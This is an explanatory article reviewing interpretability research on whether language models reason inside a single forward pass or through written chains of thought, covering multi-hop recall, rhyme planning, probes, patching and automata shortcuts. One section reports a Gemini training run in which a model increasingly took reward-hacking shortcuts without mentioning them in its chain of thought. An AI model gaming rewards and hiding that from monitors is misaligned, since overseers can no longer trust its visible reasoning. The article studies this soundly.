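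The swap that produced "Sacramento" is stronger evidence because the prediction was so specific. Damaging a network can easily cause a wrong answer, but there is no reason to expect random damage to produce the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from a separate run on the prompt about Oakland, so these features also had to work in a context where they don't normally occur. Other replacements worked too, although features for places that aren't US states sometimes had to be injected more strongly. The researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit.

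Some of the agreement between the graph and the tests was guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues intervened by holding the activations in earlier layers at chosen values, which forces certain effects inside the network to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the method doesn't fix in advance.

The swap also doesn't measure how much the two-step route contributed to the original answer. The direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" was also active, and the researchers chose how strongly to suppress one state and inject another. They showed that the two-step route can determine the answer, but the direct route might have been enough on an ordinary run.

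In a related experiment, no such direct route was obvious. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the features most responsible for the answer were largely the same in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question was in. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language, and replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer.

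Surface cues do not easily explain these results, since the Chinese prompt shares almost no text with the English one. The model seems to represent the operation, the word and the language as separate parts that it can recombine. But the synonym features had to be raised to about six times their normal activation, and interventions that strong may push a network into states it never reaches by itself.

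### When the steps don't connect

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, a 2025 study of how models combine operations, describes earlier work that also found separate hops, resolved in different layers and at different token positions. But models often fail to combine two facts even when they can recall each one. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), mechanistic studies have found that a model may correctly retrieve the bridge entity and then not use it in its higher layers. This could happen if "Texas" appears only after the layers that store facts about Texas.

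Shortcuts can hide this weakness, since a model that associates "Dallas" directly with "Austin" can answer correctly without combining facts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance falls by nearly a factor of three when researchers remove such shortcuts. The survey also cites work in which a hidden representation of the intermediate, or "bridge", entity appeared when the model combined facts rather than using a shortcut, which supports Lindsey and colleagues' reading of their "Texas" features.

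*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the model doesn't need to know any facts. The prompt gives three birth years and three statements that people were born in the same year, then asks a question that requires combining two of these sentences. A model that guesses among the three years is right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text, answered about half of the questions correctly. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing.

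The ability had only begun to emerge in these models, which were the largest in the study. Leading commercial models are much larger, so they may do better. The result still suggests that the Dallas question is an unusually easy case, because a model has seen both facts it needs many times during training.

### Chaining numbers

Arithmetic is a cleaner test, because researchers can generate problems that the model has never seen. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 network from scratch on problems with up to five steps of addition and subtraction modulo 23. Each step after the first used the result of the previous one, and the model had to give the answer immediately. The test problems contained no calculations from the training problems, so the network couldn't rely on remembered intermediate results.

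When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the network learned to solve all the problems. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never trained on any that long.

Lin and colleagues used activation patching to find out how. They changed the numbers in the first two steps, sometimes changing the result of the second step and sometimes leaving it the same. For example, 4 + 6 followed by adding 5 gives 15, and so does 4 + 1 followed by adding 10. Patching the activations just after the second step had a large effect on the answer if the result was different, but only a small effect if it was the same. Those activations therefore carried the result more than the numbers that produced it. The network also failed completely when the researchers restricted its attention to the current step, and recovered quickly once it could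 also attend to the previous one.

A second network, trained on the same problems with the steps in random order, learned something else. It got only about 40% of five-step problems right. Its errors depended heavily on whether a problem subtracted a variable, as this one does:

m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m, b = z + 22

The correct calculation gives m = 11, z = 0 and b = 22. But a solver who ignores the variables and strings the numbers together would compute 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, which is 21 modulo 23. If the middle step were z = m − 11 instead, the same shortcut would give 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. The network got at least 90% of five-step problems right when no step subtracted a variable. With one such subtraction it got 20% or less, and with two it got about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 numbers.

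Large models showed the same weakness. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer three-step problems directly, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from none to two. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables. Lin and colleagues conclude that large models, which learn from text where premises come in any order, probably rely on the shortcut too.

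The evidence for GPT-4o and the other large models in this test, which date from 2024, is only behavioural because nobody examined their internals. Subtracting a variable might also be harder for a model that works step by step, although the first GPT-2 network had little trouble with it. The shortcut is more than a stored association, since chaining the ten numbers of a nine-step problem in one pass takes a good deal of computation. It is a heuristic that is correct for problems of one form and wrong for others.

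Lin and colleagues say that even the successful network relied on a fixed pattern, because it never had to work out which variable belonged where. They are right that this limits what it learned, but the network did compute intermediate results and use them in later steps, on problems longer than any in its training. The experiment shows that a transformer can do this within one forward pass, and that whether it learns to depends on its training data.

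### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In the Dallas question, the model uses the intermediate result to produce the next word. A model writing verse may also need to represent a word that it won't write until the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

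The researchers found "rabbit" and "habit" features active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both candidates. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the right sound and a suitable meaning together favouring "rabbit" only near the end of the line.

These features also affected the words in between. In the attribution graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which led towards "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote a line ending in "habit". They could change the planned word only by intervening at the newline token.

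They then injected "rabbit" or "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." The model built a sentence that led up to the word, whereas a simple push towards the word would have made the model output it at once. In one printed example, the "rabbit" injection produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature may encode the animal as much as the word.

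Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some of these features, or Claude may not always plan. Because Claude is a closed model, outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment, but three groups have since looked for planning in open models.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activations for lines with one rhyme from those for lines with another, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations at the end of the first line. When they steered Google's Gemma 2 9B away from a rhyme with "wing", its second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that planning of this kind is universal in language models, even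 small ones.

Steering often worked best on the last word of the first line, so it may have changed only the sound the model later rhymed with, rather than any plan for the second line. Maar and colleagues have some evidence against this. They took second lines that the models had written without steering, removed the last word, and had the models complete them without the first line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading towards it.

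Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, drew a more cautious conclusion about Qwen-3, a family of Chinese open models. They count something as a plan only if it causes a later word and also shapes the words before it so that the later word fits. In the larger models, steering the rhyme features changed the final rhyme, but the new lines didn't make the new rhyme any easier to produce than the old lines did. In most couplets, the model wrote the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the end of a line of verse caused the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. The first line was still in the prompt in this test, which may partly explain why the result differs from that of Maar and colleagues.

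Hanna and Ameisen did find planning over a shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Features for the upcoming noun were already active at the word "is". Removing them made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold in cases where the model had failed made "an" much more likely.

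Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished what models represent from what they use. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline. Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then took the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. The replacement had almost no effect on the other two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept using the last word of the first line.

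Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan for "rabbit" therefore seems to be a real but far from universal way to write a couplet. The simpler method of looking back for the rhyme when the line is almost finished also works. A reader could not tell from the finished poem which method a model had used.

### Whether recall and inference are separable

If reasoning in these models were only recall, damaging the parts that store facts should harm both equally. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for parts that the model uses for one but not the other. They gave Qwen2.5-7B thirty questions that required recall, such as what the capital of France is, and thirty that required reasoning. The reasoning questions included puzzles in which the model had to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences.

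The researchers identified some components that were more active on recall questions and others that were more active on reasoning questions, then disabled each group. Disabling the recall components reduced accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning components reduced accuracy by 14% on reasoning and 3% on recall. Disabling random components changed accuracy on either by about 2%.

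One would expect this pattern if recall and reasoning were partly separate, but the experiment is small. With thirty questions of each kind, a drop of 15% is at most four or five answers. The paper's summary mentions three families of models, but the methods describe only one. The summary also says that early layers recall and deeper layers reason, but two of the three reasoning layers the paper lists are at the very start of the network. One of the sample reasoning questions asks which continent Paris is in, which a model could answer from memory.

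Beckmann and Queloz describe better evidence from Merullo and colleagues (2025), who sorted a model's weights by how much small changes to them increase its average error over many inputs. Weights used for many different inputs score high, and weights that matter only in special cases score low. Removing the low-scoring weights made the model much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still largely reason logically and answer questions when the prompt supplied the relevant text.

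Some of the mechanisms for inference can thus work without much of what the model has memorised. Answering a question like the Dallas one, however, requires both inference and memorised facts, so recall and reasoning are not competing explanations. "Texas" and "Austin" are each recalled facts, and the inference consists in using the first to look up the second.

### Remembered or recomputed

The same issue is easier to test with mathematical word problems, since a small edit can change the answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave school problems in eleven languages to three reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They cut the models' written reasoning short at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In languages with a lot of training text, such as English, French and Chinese, the models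 answered about a fifth of the problems correctly on the first attempt with no written reasoning.

To measure this over the whole course of the reasoning, they defined a score. Let a(r) be the share of problems that the model gets right when it sees a fraction r of its written reasoning. Let g(r) be the share of those correct cases in which the visible text already contains the answer. The score is then

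∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

which is high if the model tends to know the answer before it has written it down. The largest model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. The order in which the right answer rose through the layers was similar in all the languages, which fits with the shared features that Lindsey and colleagues found. On competition problems, the score in English fell to 0.06.

A model could know the answer early because it has seen the problem before. Liu and colleagues therefore made two versions of each school problem that a model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. In one, they changed a single number so that the old answer became wrong, and in the other, they reworded the problem but kept its meaning.

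When a number in a problem was changed and the models could not write out their reasoning, they still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. This figure overstates how much they had memorised, because about a tenth of the edits did not change the correct answer. It usually fell to about 20% when the models could write out their reasoning. When the problems were reworded, the models typically solved more than 70% of them without written reasoning, and the largest model solved 81% in English.

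Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recompute their answers. The rewording test is evidence against the models relying on memory of exact wording, especially as some of the loss may be due to chance. The researchers selected problems that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts, so it might have missed some on a second try even if they were unchanged. But the reworded problems kept their numbers, so a model could still have recognised them.

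Changing the numbers is a better test of memory, but the reported figures cover only how often a model repeated the old answer. A model that no longer gives the old answer may have computed the new one or may be wrong, so accuracy on the edited problems would be more informative. The two tests make pure memorisation unlikely for most of these problems, but they don't show how much the models recompute.

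These edits change the question and don't show what happens inside the network. The clearest evidence still comes from interventions on the network itself. Replacing the internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California" made the model answer "Sacramento", and replacing one planned rhyme with another usually made it write a line leading to the new word. So at least some answers depend on intermediate representations that researchers can change with predictable results.

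## The view that reasoning happens in a sequence of written steps

Most people think of reasoning as a process that takes time. Quanta Magazine describes its basic procedure as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps, each following logically from the ones before. If reasoning works this way, the natural place to look for it in a language model is the chain of thought, where each step can depend on everything the model has already written. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with hundreds of dependent steps has to extend over many passes connected by the text.

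The layers in a single pass also run in sequence, though. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the Dallas question, its "Texas" features helped activate "Austin" without the model writing anything in between. So the premise that reasoning takes time doesn't by itself show that reasoning happens in text. The argument is stronger for long problems, but even there the written words might only accompany the reasoning steps.

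Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning, or just told the model to think step by step. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024.

### How a written step re-enters the network

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, describe the process as a loop of two operations:

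c_t = f(x, y₁ … y_t), and then y_{t+1} ~ g(c_t)

Here x is the prompt, and y₁ … y_t are the tokens the model has written so far. The function f stands for all the layers, c_t is the vector they produce at the last position, and g gives the probabilities for the next token.

Suppose a model works out "Texas" two-thirds of the way through its layers. Only the remaining layers can use the result in that pass. If the model writes "Texas", the word enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it.

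Attention also carries information from earlier positions, but only from lower layers to higher ones. A head in layer 10 can read what the first nine layers produced at an earlier position, but not the output of layer 30. Only the written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. This is why written steps let a transformer solve problems that a single pass can't, as a formal result confirms.

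A token carries much less information than the activations at its position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one token carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 16 bits, while the activations consist of thousands of numbers. A chain of thought includes both words that anyone can read and activations that the reader doesn't see, and an experimenter who changes a word also changes the activations.

### Answers that form during the writing

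Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested when a model works out its answer. They used small sets of equations such as this one:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

The prompt included three worked examples, and the model followed their format. It copied out both equations, worked out that B is 5, substituted 5 for B in the first equation and got 6 for A. For each layer and token position, the researchers trained linear probes to read the values of A and B from the activations. The test problems shared no sums with the problems used to train the probes, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising sums such as 2 + 3 = 5.

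In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the question got A right only 18% of the time and B about half the time. During the written solution, probes read both values almost perfectly. B became readable around when the model wrote "B = 5", and A only around the last equation, in each case a few tokens before the number appeared. Eight other models showed the same pattern. When a problem contained an equation that the answer didn't need, no probe could read its value reliably, so the model may never have worked it out.

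A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in another form, so Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching. They held the written text fixed and replaced the activations for one equation and four layers at a time with those from a run on a different problem. Patching the later written steps could change the final answer to that of the other problem, while patching the question had little effect. The dependence was also local. The number after "B =" depended on the "B = 2 + 3" that the model had just written, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question.

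This is causal evidence that the model computes as it writes and that each step uses a recent one. The examples in the prompt favoured this result by showing the model exactly which steps to write. On other tasks, the model may settle on an answer before it writes the steps. Kudo and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Kyle Cox in which a probe could predict the answer to questions about sport from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, but was less accurate on a task that required logical deduction.

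Even on the sums, the text sometimes didn't match the activations. When Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, wrote a wrong value, the probes had often decoded the right one from its activations at an earlier token. The researchers don't know why the model then wrote a different value.

### The meaning of the words and the extra computation

A longer chain of thought gives the network more passes, so it might help regardless of its content. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Zhang and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B several kinds of text after a problem. Some were chains of thought written by the model itself or by related models. The controls were a string of dots as long as the model's own chain, the question repeated up to five times, and a chain of thought for an unrelated problem. The researchers then measured how well a probe could predict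 the right answer from the vector at the last position.

None of the controls improved the probe's accuracy. When a model processed another model's chain, its activations came to resemble the other model's, and the probe's accuracy moved towards the level it reached on that other model. Chains from DeepSeek-R1 improved the activations of the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the text matters much more than the extra computation or the differences between the models' weights.

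Swapping the text is an intervention, so it shows that the text causes the change in activations. But a probe measures only what information the activations contain, and a chain of thought from a stronger model is more likely to include the right answer. The probe's score could improve because the network copies that answer without following the steps that led to it.

The researchers also measured how often the probe gave a higher score to a problem the model went on to answer correctly than to one it got wrong, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was always below 60% before any writing, and between 62% and 90% after the chain of thought, depending on the model and task. So the models weren't just writing down an answer they already had, although this comparison is only a correlation. On an easy deduction task, however, the probe was nearly perfect at the start, and its accuracy tended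 to fall as the models wrote.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein looked for the effect of chain-of-thought prompting in individual features. They ran school maths problems through two small models, once with three worked solutions in the prompt and once with the question alone. They then moved features from the first run into the second. This raised the probability of the right answer in the model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million.

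Moving features is a causal test, but it doesn't quite test a chain of thought, because the researchers took the activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their result shows that reading worked examples changes the network in a useful way, which could be true even if the model's own steps had no effect.

### Dots, wrong steps and steps that do nothing

Other experiments suggest that models can do without meaningful steps. Quanta Magazine describes *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, a 2024 New York University paper by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Each dot adds a position at which the network can compute, and later positions can use the result through attention. But every dot has the same embedding, so a dot can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. The network can therefore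 run more computations in parallel, but not a longer series of dependent steps.

Kambhampati's lab reported in 2025 that replacing a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task. In the same work, a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still gave the right solution. Both results fit Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval.

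These findings seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, whose model did not benefit from dots or irrelevant chains. Training may explain the difference. A network trained on problems followed by dots can learn to compute at those positions, and one trained on bad traces can learn to work around them. Ordinary training does not reward either skill. If this explanation is right, the results with dots and swapped traces show that a transformer can reach some answers without meaningful text, but not that commercial models usually do.

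Weiyan Shi and colleagues, at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied leading open reasoning models trained in the ordinary way. They found that between 30% and 60% of the models' "thinking steps" had very little causal effect on their answers to maths questions. Removing half of the steps barely reduced performance.

That is a good reason not to read every line of a chain as part of the reasoning. But 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect, and a step can be useful without changing the answer in a particular case. For example, deleting a check that found a sum correct doesn't change the answer. If the model has written a result twice, deleting either copy may not change the answer, though deleting both would.

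### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage models to write faithful chains of thought. Training on the text of those chains can make them less faithful.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of this. The figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, come from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The run put direct training pressure on the model's chain of thought. The researchers tracked reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut rather than by doing the task.

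During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the chain of thought, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run, the researchers hid the chain of thought from the grader, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

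The comparison run makes this fairly good causal evidence that the pressure on the text changed what the model wrote. It also shows that the model could take many of these shortcuts without writing about them, so writing about them wasn't a necessary step in those cases. Google compared text with behaviour and didn't trace the activations, so the finding doesn't show where the model made its choice. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The result also covers only one kind of content, and a model can leave a shortcut out of its text while still depending on the arithmetic it writes there.

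Newer models may depend less on written steps. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that base models reason better without a chain of thought if they predict text better or have certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Both trends would make that text a poorer guide to what the network is doing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers see less of the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra in its visible text.

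### When the answer follows the text

Some models appear to use their written steps and others to ignore them. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that these are two ends of a spectrum, and that a model's place on it depends on its training text. A model learns to reason in steps if the next token in that text depends only on the few most recent ones, but falls back on recognising patterns if it depends on a large amount of earlier text.

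In one argument, each short stretch of recent text is a point, and each possible next token is an edge leading to another point. A complete chain of thought is a path along these edges. A small number of edges can form a huge number of paths. For example, ten choices in a row with two options each give 20 edges but 1,024 paths. A model that learns the edges can combine them into paths it has never seen.

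Nadgir and colleagues prove that a model needs at most |E|/ε random examples to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths, where |E| is the number of edges. If a fraction p of all paths use a particular edge, the chance that n random examples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected share of paths lost because of that edge is therefore at most p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than 1/n. Summed over all edges, the expected loss is less than |E|/n. Consistent with this, small transformers learned to produce over 95% of the paths in artificial data after training on as little as one path in a hundred billion.

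The researchers then trained a small Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version wrote each operation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", followed by the resulting equation, and got 97% of the answers right. A second version wrote only the operations and got 59% right, hardly better than the 56% of a third version that gave the answer immediately. About one in six of the second version's correct answers came after an incorrect series of operations.

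To test which versions relied on their text, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as "add 5 to both sides". A solver that works in steps has to undo this. When these replacements were most frequent, the version that wrote out every equation gave 190 correct answers, while the version that wrote only operations gave 428. When the researchers instead inserted an equation from a different problem, the version that wrote out every equation tended to ignore its earlier work and solve the inserted equation.

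These causal tests of the text show that the accurate model was also easier to mislead, because it used what it had written. This helps reconcile the earlier findings, since a chain of thought can determine the answer in one model and have almost no effect on it in another with the same architecture.

Length alone doesn't explain the benefit. In a second task, models answered questions about where characters in a story would look for an object. A version that kept a running record of the characters' beliefs and where objects were scored 87%, while one that narrated the changes at similar length scored 44%. A version that picked out the key sentences, in only about 38 tokens, scored 69%. The researchers measured answers rather than probe accuracy, so this is better evidence than Zhang and colleagues' experiment that content matters.

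It is less clear that the model that ignored its written steps was recognising patterns. Nadgir and colleagues infer this partly because its accuracy was about the same without them. But a network can also compute several dependent steps within one forward pass, as Lin and colleagues showed with modular sums. Nobody examined this model's internal computations to see which it was doing.

The researchers also tested whether larger models could work from recent text. They restricted the attention of Qwen3-14B so that it could read only the prompt and its latest tokens. With the latest 70 tokens, it kept three-quarters of its usual accuracy on school maths problems, although its correct solutions typically ran to about a thousand tokens. When it could read 70 random earlier tokens instead, its accuracy fell to zero. This suggests that recent text holds most of what the model needs for the next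 step. However, earlier text could still influence the model indirectly, because the activations at recent tokens had drawn on tokens further back.

### Words that acquire new meanings

Written steps may also help by changing how the network represents the problem. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studies this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, using a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The model can pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks. A "mystery" version of the puzzle keeps the same rules but replaces the names of these actions with misleading words, so familiar associations no longer help. For example, "attack" may mean picking up a block.

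QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and about a third of the mystery ones, typically after writing 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across different sets of words. It did worst with words that suggested another coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting, presumably because their usual meanings were harder to ignore. When the words were random strings, the model recognised the original puzzle and took a much shorter route, so the researchers excluded that set from their main analysis.

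The researchers recorded the activations for each action word as the chain of thought grew. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the representations of different words for the same action, such as "attack" and other words used for picking up a block, became more similar to each other. They also became easier to distinguish from the representations of words for other actions.

This observation is correlational, so the team tested it by steering. They took refined representations from successful solutions and mixed them into the activations on new puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500:

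h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

Here h is the original activation, v is the refined one, and the result is rescaled to the length of h. In the early layers, even random vectors improved accuracy, perhaps by weakening the misleading meanings. From about layer 20, the refined representations helped more than random vectors. The best were averages over many sets of words. Averaging should preserve an action's role while removing the particular word for it.

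The effects are causal but modest. The gain reached about 10 percentage points for some sets of words but was smaller on average. In a reverse test, subtracting the refined representations lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. The model also remained reasonably accurate when a single vector replaced the representations of all the actions, so it must have had other ways to track them, perhaps partly through the text.

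When the original base model was given QwQ-32B's chains of thought, its representations changed in much the same way. So the base model already had the ability to adapt, and the reasoning training produced a model that writes enough useful text for the adaptation to happen. QwQ-32B went on writing for thousands of tokens after the steering, so the better representations may have helped by leading to better steps. The written steps and the representations seem to depend on each other in this case.

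### Reasoning as a path

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, make a broader claim about structure and steps. They treat a piece of reasoning as a path through activation space. After each step of a text, they take the average activation over that step's tokens, y_t. They call the change from one step to the next its velocity:

Δy_t = y_t − y_{t−1}

They also measure how sharply the path bends by taking three points on it and finding the circle that passes through them. A smaller circle means greater curvature.

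To separate logic from subject matter, researchers used GPT-5 to write texts based on 30 logical structures, each with 8 to 16 steps. The texts applied the same structures to 20 topics, such as weather and sport, in four languages. If a model represents only the surface of a text, its representations of two weather arguments with different structures should be more similar than those of a weather argument and a sport argument with the same structure.

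The positions themselves depended most on surface features. In the smallest Qwen3 model, texts in the same language had an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.26 for texts with the same logic. Curvature depended more on logic, with a correlation of 0.53 for texts that shared the same logic, 0.11 for those that shared a topic, and 0.13 for those that shared a language. Velocity followed the same order as curvature, but the similarity for shared logic was only 0.17. Other Qwen models and a Llama model gave similar results.

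Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic governs the path and that their results challenge the "stochastic parrot" view. Their evidence is entirely correlational. The models read texts that GPT-5 had written, and the researchers neither changed the activations nor tested whether the models could solve any problems. They acknowledge that their theory covers understanding but not generation.

The similarity could also have a simpler explanation. Texts built on the same template are likely to have their conditions, assumptions and conclusions in the same places, and a model might represent each kind of sentence in a characteristic way without following the argument. The similarity in velocity and curvature almost vanished when the researchers shuffled the steps, which shows that order matters. But shuffling also changes where each kind of sentence appears and which kinds are next to it, so the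 simpler explanation is still possible. A better test would be to bend a path towards that of another argument and see whether the model reached that argument's conclusion.

### What training for reasoning changes

If reasoning models succeed because they write better steps, reinforcement learning may change little of what a network represents before it starts to write. Zhang and colleagues found this in their Qwen models. Across training stages, the probe's accuracy before any writing typically rose by less than 5 percentage points, while the accuracy of the written answers rose much more.

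Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, draw a more sceptical conclusion from a similar pattern. They used reinforcement learning to teach three small language models tic-tac-toe, requiring them to give their reasoning before each move. The trained models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and task format, compared with at most 8% for untrained models required to use the same answer format.

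Rotating or reflecting a board doesn't change the game in any way that matters, but the models chose the corresponding move on the rotated or reflected board only about 57% of the time. When the researchers drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words, the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44%.

Nagar and Tan then examined the activations at the end of the prompt. Training made the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle layers, but boards that called for the same strategy, such as blocking a threat, never formed clear groups. Before training, probes could already read whose turn it was and the stage of the game perfectly. They were less accurate on strategy and symmetry, and training didn't improve their accuracy. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models became better at using information explicit in the prompt, without developing more abstract representations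 of the game.

The probes are correlational, but Nagar and Tan also patched activations between 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. Replacing the activations at the answer position in layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases. It chose that move in 10 cases without patching, and in 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same replacement in three earlier layers had no effect, and neither did steering the model along the middle-layer direction for whose turn it was. So information about the board determines the move in the late layers, and not through the arrangement that had looked prominent in the middle layers.

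These tests mostly don't examine the written reasoning. A model that works out a threat step by step needn't represent that threat before it starts writing, just as Qwen2.5-7B didn't represent the value of A before writing its sums. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that their measurements would miss anything the network builds temporarily during the chain of thought. To find out whether these models had learned to reason about strategy, researchers would have to look for representations of threats and forks in the activations at the written steps, then change those representations and see whether the move changed too.

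## Whether a step-by-step computation can be done in parallel

Some problems are stated as a series of steps but can be solved without following the steps in order. If someone flips a light switch 1,001 times, an observer who knows whether the light started on or off can tell its final state because 1,001 is odd, without tracking each flip. A network that used methods like this could do in a few layers what seems to require a thousand steps. The two views of where reasoning happens therefore disagree about how many problems allow such methods, a question that mathematics can partly answer.

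### Eight shuffles in three rounds

Suppose three cups stand in the order A B C, and someone swaps two of them eight times.

| Shuffle | Places swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left and middle | B A C |
| 2 | middle and right | B C A |
| 3 | left and right | A C B |
| 4 | left and middle | C A B |
| 5 | middle and right | C B A |
| 6 | middle and right | C A B |
| 7 | left and middle | A C B |
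| 8 | left and right | B C A |

A solver who works down the table needs eight steps in a row, because each line depends on the one above. Another solver could combine the shuffles in pairs before looking at the cups. Shuffles 1 and 2 together move the leftmost cup to the right end, whichever cup it is, and so do shuffles 3 and 4. Shuffles 5 and 6 cancel out, while 7 and 8 bring the rightmost cup to the left end. None of these four results depends on the others, so four helpers could work them out at the same time.

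In the second round, the solver combines the pairs. Moving the leftmost cup to the right end twice is the same as moving the rightmost cup to the left end once, so that is the combined effect of shuffles 1 to 4, and also of shuffles 5 to 8. In the third round, the solver combines the two halves, which turns A B C into C A B and then into B C A, as in the table.

This works because shuffles are associative, meaning that (ab)(cd) gives the same result as ((ab)c)d. The total work is about the same, but it takes three rounds instead of eight. Doubling the number of shuffles adds one round, so a thousand shuffles take ten rounds and a million take twenty.

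Before the final answer, the second solver computes the order after shuffles 2 and 4, but not after shuffles 3, 5, 6 or 7. It also computes results that are not in the table, such as the joint effect of shuffles 5 to 8. A researcher who looked inside this solver for the order after shuffle 5 would not find it, but this would not show that the solver had guessed.

### Shortcuts to finite-state machines

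Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can use this method for any finite-state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed set of states Q, and each input moves it to a new state by a fixed rule δ:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here σ_t is the input at step t and q_t is the state after it. The light switch is a machine with two states, and the three cups are a machine with six. Each input is a function from states to states, and these functions can be combined in pairs, as shuffles can. Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can therefore find the state after each of T inputs with a number of layers proportional to log T. Its MLP width only has to grow with the square of the number of states.

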